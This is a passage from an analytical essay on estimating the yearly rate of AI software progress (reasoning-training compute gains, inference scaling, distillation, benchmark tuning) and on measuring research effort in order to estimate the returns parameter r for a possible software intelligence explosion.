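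Better software can also make the estimate too high if the ordinary model in the pair scores above the curve. Suppose the 10-unit model scored 50 percent instead of 40. The curve reaches 50 percent at about 32 units, so reasoning training added a factor of only about 3, while the method still gives 10. An analyst can avoid this error by dividing by the compute at which the curve reaches the ordinary model's score, instead of the compute that model used.

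Extrapolation is harder to correct. A strong reasoning model may outscore every ordinary model in its family, so an ordinary model would need more compute to match it than any real training run has used. Ho and Berg note that there is not enough text for a pretraining run many factors of 10 larger than xAI's Grok 4's. Developers could use synthetic text, but it would probably change how scores rise with compute. Nobody knows which way this biases the result, but the errors can be huge. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of Google's PaLM models, they got a 1,700-fold compute gain on a mathematics benchmark for a version fine-tuned on scientific papers. Letting the model answer many times and submit its most common answer raised the figure to 1.2 million. They considered some of these results implausibly high.

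A sigmoid flattens near its ceiling, so small differences in score there correspond to large differences in compute. If it takes twice the compute to go from 50 to 55 percent, it takes about 13 times the compute to go from 90 to 95 percent.

The gain can also look large when pretraining does little to raise scores on a benchmark. On Mock AIME, ordinary models improved slowly, so matching a reasoning model would take an enormous amount of pretraining. The gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget was 4 times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond, and part of that difference may arise because pretraining does little to improve performance on contest mathematics. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that a high compute-equivalent gain sometimes means only that extra compute does not help.

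The choice of benchmarks biases the estimate upward as a measure of the gain across AI research as a whole, because most benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers, where reasoning training works best. The bias is probably larger than the small share of benchmarks with no gain would suggest, because tasks without checkable answers rarely become benchmarks.

Ho and Berg call their numbers highly uncertain, but consider them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks. A tenfold gain is a reasonable starting value for tasks with checkable answers, but it is probably too high for research work in general.

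### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Ho and Berg point out a flaw in their even split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, so the half they attribute to training partly reflects longer reasoning.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used the same data and allowed for those extra tokens in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted benchmark scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie close to a straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies a little below it. The gap at equal token counts is the gain from training at the same running cost. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers.

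| Benchmark | Points gained at equal tokens | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Straight lines like these cannot continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found a levelling-off in open models similar to the one MIRI found. When Ord considered an S-shaped trend for Mock AIME, longer answers still accounted for most of the gain.

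Ord measures percentage points and Ho and Berg measure multiples of compute, so their splits are not directly comparable, but Ord's lines allow a rough conversion. On MATH level 5, the 28 points took about 30 times as many tokens, so 6 points would have taken about twice as many. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.4 on Mock AIME and at least 4 on GPQA Diamond. Ord elsewhere treats 1,000 times as much inference compute as equivalent to about 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, the gain at equal tokens is equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 times as much pretraining on the mathematics benchmarks and at least 2.5 times as much on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg's factor of 3 for training is therefore plausible for science questions but looks too high for mathematics.

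Software progress includes more than the equal-token part of the gain, because reasoning training also taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, and that ability came from better methods. An estimate of r should therefore start from the full gain and make a deduction for the extra compute that longer answers use, as in the earlier example where fewer copies of a reasoning model could run.

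Comparisons of token counts also need a fixed task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models now use more compute partly because they complete larger tasks, which is different from thinking longer about the same question.

### What more reinforcement learning adds

Developers can also improve reasoning models by spending more compute on reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times more thinking compute raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the slope. At that slope, matching 100 times more thinking compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement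 learning compute.

OpenAI's later models fit the same pattern. Scores on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same performance. Ord combines this with the exchange rate between thinking and training to estimate that it would take a million times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from the hundredfold growth in pretraining compute between one GPT generation and the next.

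Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that this evidence is thin. The slopes come from a few points on one company's charts. Better algorithms can also change them. In experiments at a much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it used a tiny share of total training compute, so o1 and o3 may show the method at its least efficient. The essay's objection that OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes is weaker, because Ord found a version of the chart with the relative compute marked, and it confirms the hundredfold range. The 10,000 figure is a fair description of OpenAI's first reasoning models, but a poor basis for predicting later ones.

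The cost of running a model to reach a given score also falls. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27 percent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A compute-equivalent gain based on each model's best score does not capture this kind of progress.

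### Single techniques before reasoning models

Davidson and colleagues relied on published papers rather than running experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with a new technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold. Toolformer gained nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translation system.

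Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and Ho gives the usual range as 5 to 30. Fine-tuning a model to use one of them typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain it, but some techniques made the model need about 100 times as much compute to run.

These estimates depend heavily on the models and benchmarks used. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 9 from prompting PaLM models to reason step by step on school mathematics problems. But the largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and so inflated the gain. With data from a different set of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, though most of these benchmarks were also less mathematical. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula gave a meaningless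 0.05.

Multiplying the gains from several techniques usually gives far too large a number. DeepMind added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, its system for programming contests, and the share of problems solved by a model with a billion parameters rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. Three of the six steps slightly lowered the score. Davidson and colleagues estimate the combined gain at a factor of about 6, whereas multiplying six typical gains of 5 would give more than 15,000.

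Techniques often fix the same mistakes. A model that already reasons at length has little to gain from a prompt that tells it to work step by step. Other gains apply to different tasks, so a calculator's benefit in arithmetic cannot be multiplied by a web browser's benefit on factual questions. The published gains are also selected, because researchers tend to report the benchmarks where their technique does well, and Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain they could calculate on each benchmark.

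Techniques can reinforce one another. Fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers gave a gain above 67 on two mathematics benchmarks, and adding the vote among many answers raised the lower bound to 2,000. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in such individual figures and found too few studies that tested techniques both separately and together. They suspected that combining techniques usually brings diminishing returns.

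Estimates also cannot simply multiply the gain from reasoning training by the gain from pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added less once pretraining had covered most of the skills a problem needed, and helped most when the model had seen a limited number of hard problems. The same reasoning method can therefore produce a larger or smaller gain on a new base model, so a tenfold gain over GPT-4o does not guarantee a tenfold gain over its successors.

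### Newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an update of Ho and Berg's calculation using newer models. MIRI still uses their tenfold figure in its analysis of training compute thresholds. Ho wrote in 2026 that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

Repeating the estimate would also be harder now. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that several other changes, including more inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning, arrived within the same few months as the first reasoning models, so the line between reasoning and ordinary models is not clean. The compute used for reinforcement learning is also no longer negligible. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it had reached the level of pretraining compute. From that point, Ord calculates, another tenfold increase in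 reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute 5.5-fold. An analyst who still divided by pretraining compute alone would count that growth in compute as software progress.

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems. In the closest recent example, Shen and colleagues trained chess models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They varied both stages and measured the compute for each, so they knew every model's starting point and could compare extra reinforcement learning with extra pretraining. They did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

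When a model had one attempt at a puzzle, reinforcement learning consistently helped, and the best share of compute to spend on it grew with the budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, the share rose from 5 to 32 percent. When a model had 16 attempts and needed only one success, reinforcement learning did little for the larger models, and spending the compute on more pretraining often worked better. A gain measured on single attempts may therefore overstate the improvement on research tasks where a program can test many candidate answers. But the largest pretraining budget in these experiments was more than 100,000 times smaller than that of a frontier language model, so the result may not hold at that scale.

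## Turning recent gains into a yearly rate of software progress

Estimating r requires a yearly growth rate of software efficiency, which can't be calculated from a one-off compute-equivalent gain without knowing how long the gain took. A tenfold gain from reasoning training equals growth of 10 times a year if it took developers one year, 3.2 times a year if it took two, and 2.2 times a year if it took three. Most estimates avoid choosing a period by using data on many models, including each model's release date, estimated training compute and some measure of its capability.

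### A line through the cheapest models

The simpler method tracks how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed capability has fallen:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score on an index of benchmarks.
2. List the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Keep the first model, and each later one that used less compute than every model before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against date. The slope gives the yearly rate.

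If the first model to reach a performance level used 100 units of compute and another reached it a year later with 10, the rate of progress at that level is tenfold per year. The analyst repeats this at other levels and takes a median or an average.

Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI lists an estimate of this kind that Aaron Scher made in December 2025. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median across capability levels was 16× per year. The average, weighted by Scher's confidence in each level, was about 60×, much higher than the median because the estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000×. After weighing other evidence, Scher estimated 20× per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

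*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a different measure of capability. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

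Ho and colleagues then fitted lines for bands of capability 0.3 units wide. The median rate was a factor of 10 a year, with a range of 2 to 400. Rates differed widely even between overlapping bands, from a factor of 400 a year for the band from 1.2 to 1.5 to a factor of 10 for the band from 1.4 to 1.7. They had less confidence in this method than in their statistical model and used it mainly as a check.

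The results vary so much because each trend line is based on a few models, and a short time between two of them can make the slope implausibly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a more than 200-million-fold fall in a year. Most of the compute gap reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a month of research progress.

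### A model of compute, capability and date

The other method assumes a formula for how compute and software together produce capability, then fits it to the data. Ho and colleagues used:

C = k · ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability on their scale and F is its training compute. The slope k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures software quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

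They estimated k from groups of models that one developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Only three groups had enough data (Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each), and their average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, they calculated b for each of the most capable models since 2023 and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. This gives a yearly rate of software progress of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

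A small change in k has a large effect on the yearly rate, because a lower k attributes more of the improvement to software and also makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a rate of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20. Across the three groups, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

The same team tried other ways to separate compute from software. When they estimated k from all models at once, their estimate of the rate fell to 2.7 times a year. They expected this method to underestimate the rate, because larger models tend to be newer and have better software, which makes compute look more useful than it is. A regression of capability on both compute and release date gave 20 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 40, but the two effects are hard to separate because newer models also tended to use more compute. The same benchmark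 results therefore support central estimates from under 3 to 20 times a year, depending on the method.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI gives the paper's rate of software progress as a factor of 3 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the unrounded continuous growth rate as 1.27, which is a factor of 3.6 a year. Compute for the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year, so software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons.

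Whitfill and colleagues derive this rate from a model in which they assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. In that model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute, and software alone can't cause an explosion. This matters for r because an analyst who uses their rate to ask whether software could accelerate on fixed chips has to reject part of the model that produced it.

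### When laboratories have different software

Parker Whitfill also objected to the 2024 study behind the 8-month halving time for pretraining. Its statistical model assumed that software quality depended only on the date, so every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Ho, who led the study, reports in his Epoch AI essay that Whitfill thought this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as 9 times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

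An invented example shows how the bias arises. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a capability score, that the best models gain 10 points a year, and that their compute grows fourfold a year. Compute then explains about 6 of the 10 points. The other 4 are equivalent to about 2.5 times as much compute, so software multiplies effective compute by about 2.5 a year.

The analyst doesn't know how much extra compute raises a model's score, and infers it by comparing two laboratories in the same year, one of which uses ten times as much compute as the other. The analyst assumes that their software is equally efficient. If the software of the laboratory with more compute is actually 3 times as efficient, its model scores 14.8 points higher. The analyst then concludes that compute explains almost the whole yearly gain, and estimates software progress at 1.2 times a year. If that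 laboratory's software is instead a third as efficient, the gap is only 5.2 points, and the estimate of software progress rises to about 20 times a year.

Differences of this size do occur. In a comment on Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader compared DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 with two families of openly published models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Steve Byrnes replied that Gopher had probably benefited from better training data, including far more books. Data counts as software here, so even if he is right, the comparison still puts DeepMind's software well ahead of that behind the 2023 models.

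Ho and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their main result by estimating k within one developer's models, but that result relies on only three groups of Llama models.

### The cost of running a model

The estimates so far concern training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a benchmark at a given level of performance. For frontier models, that cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of the fall. To isolate software progress, they looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall by a factor of about 3 a year.

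Tadepalli reports a factor of 3.2 a year for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025 and relies on only a few models.

This estimate accounts for long answers better than the training estimates do. The price of running a whole benchmark includes every token the model writes, so an improvement that raises the score as much as doubling compute would, but also doubles the length of the answers, does not automatically count as progress. But the estimate covers only performance that an earlier model had already reached. The same study found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

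Tadepalli argues that running efficiency is the right rate for the feedback loop. He gives the 3.2 figure half the weight in a pooled estimate and divides the rest equally among three others:

- The 2024 pretraining series, at 2.7 times a year.
- Computer vision, at 2.5 times a year.
- The part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale, at 1.1 times a year. This comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes only a factor of 2.6 out of a total gain of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that help equally at every scale.

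The pooled rate of software progress is about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The scale-independent figure suits a question about fixed compute, and leaving it out would raise the rate to about 3. None of the three training figures includes reasoning training, so the pooled rate is of little use for estimating how much post-training adds.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

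A line through the models that need the least compute for their capability measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an existing model's capability. A software intelligence explosion depends instead on how much further the best developers could get with the compute they have. Catching up is easier because a follower knows that the result is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train on the outputs of a stronger model.

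The first model to reach a level may also have used far more compute than it needed, so a successor that uses a reasonable amount appears to show a large software gain. Ho and colleagues found the expected gap when they repeated their main calculation for the models with the best software instead of the most capable models. The rate rose from 6x to 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

Distillation from a larger model can account for much of the difference. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. An analyst who counts only the smaller model's compute records a 33-fold gain, but training both models took 3 percent more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation reduced the compute needed to train a second model, but it did not let anyone train a better model than BERT with the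 same compute.

An estimate of training efficiency at the frontier should therefore leave out distillation or count the teacher's compute, while an estimate of running efficiency should include distillation.

Distilled models are hard to exclude because companies often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues thought that even OpenAI's o3 might be partly distilled from GPT-4.5. They excluded distilled models from their main estimate, then repeated it with them included, which also let them use Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models to estimate k. The rate fell only from 6x to 5x a year. This is weak evidence that distillation doesn't matter, because the main estimate may also include undisclosed distilled models.

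### Tuning to benchmarks

Developers can also improve scores by training for particular tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by dividing recent benchmarks into 9 on which a major developer had reported a score and 10 on which none had. Models were on average 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. This difference, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, was not statistically significant.

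An effect of this size could still matter for the yearly rate. If the whole 0.12 had built up in one year, the true rise in b would be 0.18 instead of 0.30, and software progress would be about 3x a year instead of 6x. If it had built up over two years, the rate would be about 4x. The test also can't detect the broader bias towards questions with checkable answers, because both groups of benchmarks share it. Ho expects benchmark tuning to overstate progress only a little, because models generalise to some extent, but he can't say by how much.

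### What a rate of three times a year measures

Byrnes argues that three estimates that seem to agree measure different things: the 8-month halving time for pretraining, the running-cost figure of 3 times a year, and a 2025 guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and presents his account as tentative, but it identifies specific ways a yearly rate can mislead.

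His explanation of the pretraining figure relies on the finding that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage had grown tenfold by 2025, the analysis would show tenfold software progress over those years, although nobody had improved the software. A commenter replied that researchers should be able to tell this apart from real progress by studying models of many sizes and dates, since later models would do no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. That is correct in principle, but it is hard to do because compute and date are strongly correlated.

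Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. This excludes the transformer, well-chosen training settings and better data, though he considers better data important. He tests the account on nanochat, a recent program for training a small model to about the level of GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training with nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests that hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, other optimisation 2.5 and better data 8. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but if the hardware figure is about right, software improved by a factor of 100, or 1.9 times a year.

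Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, falls to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60. Its engineers may record a 1.5-fold software improvement. But an outsider who calculates compute from the number of chips at a constant 60 percent has already counted that recovery, so multiplying by the engineers' figure would count it again.

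Byrnes accepts the running-cost figure and thinks distillation mostly explains it, because small models improve as their teachers do. A commenter objected that distillation should give a gain only once, since the gap between a large model and its distilled version stays about the same from one generation to the next. Byrnes answered that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size. If so, running costs fall each year partly because developers use more compute to train teachers, and the fall would slow if that compute stopped growing.

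Byrnes considers reasoning training important but does not count it as an efficiency gain. The same commenter pointed out that a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, which is an efficiency gain in the ordinary sense. The compute-equivalent gain expresses this comparison. But Byrnes is right not to count reasoning training as an efficiency gain when it produces abilities that no model without it could plausibly match.

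### How much post-training the rates include

Benchmarks test finished models, so the scores behind the estimates by Scher, by Ho and colleagues, and by Whitfill and colleagues already include some unknown share of the benefit from post-training. The compute figures mostly cover pretraining and include very little post-training compute. The estimates also leave out models whose compute can't be estimated well, such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI classes all three estimates as mostly about pretraining.

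Two other estimates include post-training by judgement. Eth and Davidson use a doubling time of 6 months, or 4x a year. Pretraining alone doubles every 8 months, or 2.8x a year, so they allow a factor of about 1.4 a year for everything else. Ho's best guess for all training is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year beyond the 8-month rate. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training alone, without explaining it. Multiplying this by the pretraining rate gives about 8.5x a year, close to Ho's guess, but gains from different stages do not multiply cleanly.

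Ho points out that 10 times a year is hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the rate implies a nearly million-fold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and methods that work better at larger scale explain much of it, but he is not sure the numbers add up. A direct comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts this improvement to 2 to 5 times a year. His figure of 10 is a guess, though it may be right for the years in which reasoning training arrived.

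### Compute hidden in reinforcement learning

Recent growth in reinforcement learning can also lead people to mistake growth in compute for software progress. Suppose a company trained last year's model with 99 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of reinforcement learning compute. This year it keeps pretraining at 99 units and raises reinforcement learning to 99. Reinforcement learning compute has grown 99-fold, but total compute has gone from 100 to 198 units.

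Suppose the new model does as well as last year's recipe would have with 10 times the compute at both stages. An analyst who counts only pretraining compute sees no growth in compute and reports a tenfold software gain, while one who counts total compute divides 10 by its 1.98-fold growth and reports a gain of about fivefold.

Neither calculation shows whether the company improved its software, since it might have run last year's reinforcement learning method, unchanged, for 99 times longer. The software gain depends on how much that extra reinforcement learning would have helped with last year's methods. If it would have helped only as much as doubling the whole recipe, software improved by a factor of 5. If it would have helped as much as scaling the recipe up 4 times, the factor is 2.5, and at 10 times, software did not improve.

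OpenAI's charts for o1, which Ord analysed, suggest that more reinforcement learning substantially improves performance on contest mathematics. Dividing by total compute therefore probably overstates software progress on such tasks while reinforcement learning was growing from a tiny share of training to a large one, because its early growth barely raised the total. Once reinforcement learning makes up half the total, the total reflects much more of its further growth.

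OpenAI's GPT-5 is a real case with some of the same features. According to Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Since capability still rose, a simple comparison attributes more than the whole improvement to software, even though some of the improvement came from the additional post-training compute.

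An analyst who knows the compute used at each stage can subtract the gain from extra reinforcement learning, using runs in which a developer varied only the amount of reinforcement learning. Without such data, the total gain divided by total compute is better treated as an upper estimate of software progress between two models of this kind.

A reasonable central value for growth in training efficiency, including post-training, is about 5 times a year, with 3 and 10 as alternatives. The two model-based estimates that best avoid measuring catch-up progress are 3.6 and 6. The true rate could be lower because of hidden compute and benchmark tuning, or higher because of post-training gains missing from the data. For running efficiency, 3 times a year is a better starting point.

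| Estimate | Software progress per year (range) | Years covered | Post-training coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pretraining study | 2.8 (1.5–64) | 2012–2023 | None |
| Scher, lines | 16 median, about 60 weighted average; own judgement 20 (2–200) | 2023–2025 | Some of the benefit, little of the compute |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 6 (1–50) | 2023–2025 | Some of the benefit, little of the compute |
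| Ho and colleagues, lines | 10 (2–400) | 2023–2025 | Same |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on date | 20 (7–40) | 2023–2025 | Same |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.6, often rounded to 3 (2–40) | 2019–2025 | Some of the benefit, little of the compute |
| Gundlach and colleagues, running cost on GPQA Diamond | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | April 2024–November 2025 | Included for open models, after the cost of longer answers |
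| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 2012–2025, mixed | Only through running costs, at half weight |
| Eth and Davidson | 4 | Judgement, starting from 2012–2023 data | An assumed factor of about 1.4 a year |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | Judgement in early 2026 | Meant to cover all of it |

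## Measuring research effort over the same years

Dividing a yearly rate of software progress by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r, but only if both rates cover the same work and the same years. If the measure of progress includes reasoning training, the measure of effort has to include the people, chips and data used for that training. If progress is measured from 2023 to 2026, growth in effort has to be measured over those years too, because companies may have hired staff and bought chips at a different pace in earlier years.

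Measuring progress and research effort over different years can cause a large error in r. Suppose that the true r is 1.5, and that research effort doubles every year for a decade and then grows 3.2-fold a year. Once progress has adjusted to each rate of effort growth, software improves 2.8-fold a year in the early period and 5.7-fold a year in the later one. Dividing the later rate of progress by the earlier growth in effort gives an r of 2.5. The opposite mistake gives 0.9, which is below the threshold.

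Published estimates contain milder versions of this mismatch. Ho and Whitfill divide the pretraining rate, which comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, by the growth of OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Cunningham and colleagues combine the older rate of progress with newer figures for staff and chips. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI argues that raising the rate of software progress from 3 times a year to 10 should raise existing estimates of r several-fold, but he says he doesn't know how fast software improved before the recent growth in post-training. If 10 times a year applies only to recent years, it can't replace the old rate in estimates that use author counts from the 2010s. Replacing 3 with 10 in the steady-state formula would also only double r, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor.

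Even when the years match, an estimate of r can be too low if effort has recently sped up, because progress takes time to respond. In the derivation by Cunningham and colleagues, the rate of progress grows at λ · gE − β · gA, and this growth is zero only in steady state. In the invented case above, with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, software would improve only 3.3-fold in the first year after effort sped up. Dividing progress by growth in effort for that year gives an r of 1.0 instead of 1.5. Averaging over several years reduces this error.

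### Which research to count

Economists had trouble matching research to results long before language models. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. They left it out because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower the price, and they found no way to add up the research behind them. Erdil and colleagues cite this case as an example of a general difficulty. They would like to choose the measure of effort that best predicts progress, but often no measure predicts it significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

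The analyst therefore has to choose a measure and justify it. A narrow count tends to overstate the growth of effort, as in computer vision, and for reasoning training the error would be extreme. Few people worked on it before 2024, so measured effort would grow very fast and r would come out close to zero. A count of everyone in machine learning includes many people whose work never reached a language model. For progress across all of training, the natural choice is to count all the research that feeds into language models, including pretraining, post-training and data work.

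### Papers, staff and research compute

Paper and author counts are public and go back decades, so most estimates for other fields use them. But they miss unpublished company work. If companies publish a shrinking share of their research, paper counts grow more slowly than effort, and the estimate of r is too high.

Staff numbers measure company effort more directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, in line with the 2.3-fold growth at OpenAI that Ho and Whitfill used. These counts include people who do no research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses headcounts for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from operations and product staff. Total staff grows at the same rate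 as research staff if researchers' share stays constant, but a company with a popular product may hire salespeople faster than scientists.

That flaw has a limited effect on r. OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025 imply that effort grew at a log rate of 1.15 a year. If software progress is 10 times a year, Ho's best guess for all training, r is ln(10) / 1.15, or 2.0. If research staff had grown 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, r would rise only to 2.2, because labour has a weight of a third. With software progress of 5 times a year, r would be 1.4, and any correction to effort would change it by the same proportion.

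Compute gets the other two thirds of the weight, so errors in measuring it matter more, and the public data are worse. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable released models and assumed that research compute was always a third of that total, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this the coarsest of their variables. Their research compute series therefore grows exactly as fast as the compute used for released models, and can't show a shift towards experiments. Released models also use only a small part of research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

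Ho and Whitfill avoided this problem by using OpenAI's spending on compute, but spending is not the same as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues show that growth in effort equals growth in research spending minus growth in input prices. They know of no suitable price index for AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute as the year before (an invented figure), OpenAI's compute would have grown about 5-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, and the estimate of r would fall from 2.0 to 1.7.

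Measuring effort by salary spending can cause the opposite error and make r too low. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field already spends heavily, extra money partly raises prices, and the newest researchers may be less productive than average. Salary spending then grows faster than useful labour. Headcount avoids the price problem but counts every hire equally.

Even a perfect count of compute might not be the right measure of research effort. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Each such experiment takes more compute as models grow, so if a company's research compute and the compute in its largest training runs both triple, it can run only as many of these experiments as before. Under this measure, the compute part of effort would barely have grown, and a given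 rate of progress would imply a much higher r.

### Research done outside the company

Counting only a company's own staff and chips also leaves out the ideas it takes from universities, competitors and other fields. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so leaving it out lowers the estimate of r, as Ho and Whitfill pointed out.

The effect depends on how much outside research contributes and how fast it grows, and nobody has good data on either. If outside research supplied 30 percent of the effort behind a company's software and grew 1.3-fold a year, total effort would grow at 0.7 × 1.15 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 0.88. With software progress of 10 times a year, r would rise from 2.0 to 2.6. With the pretraining rate that Ho and Whitfill used, it would rise from 0.96 to 1.24, crossing the threshold. Ideas from competitors matter less, because competitors' inputs have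 grown about as fast as OpenAI's.

The higher figure applies if every organisation automates its research at about the same time. If one company automates alone, it speeds up only its own 70 percent of the effort, so the figure to compare with the threshold is 0.7 × 2.6, or 1.8. That is lower than the 2.0 estimated from the company's own inputs. Leaving out academic research therefore makes r too low for the whole field, but slightly too high for a single company whose outside sources of ideas don't speed up with it.

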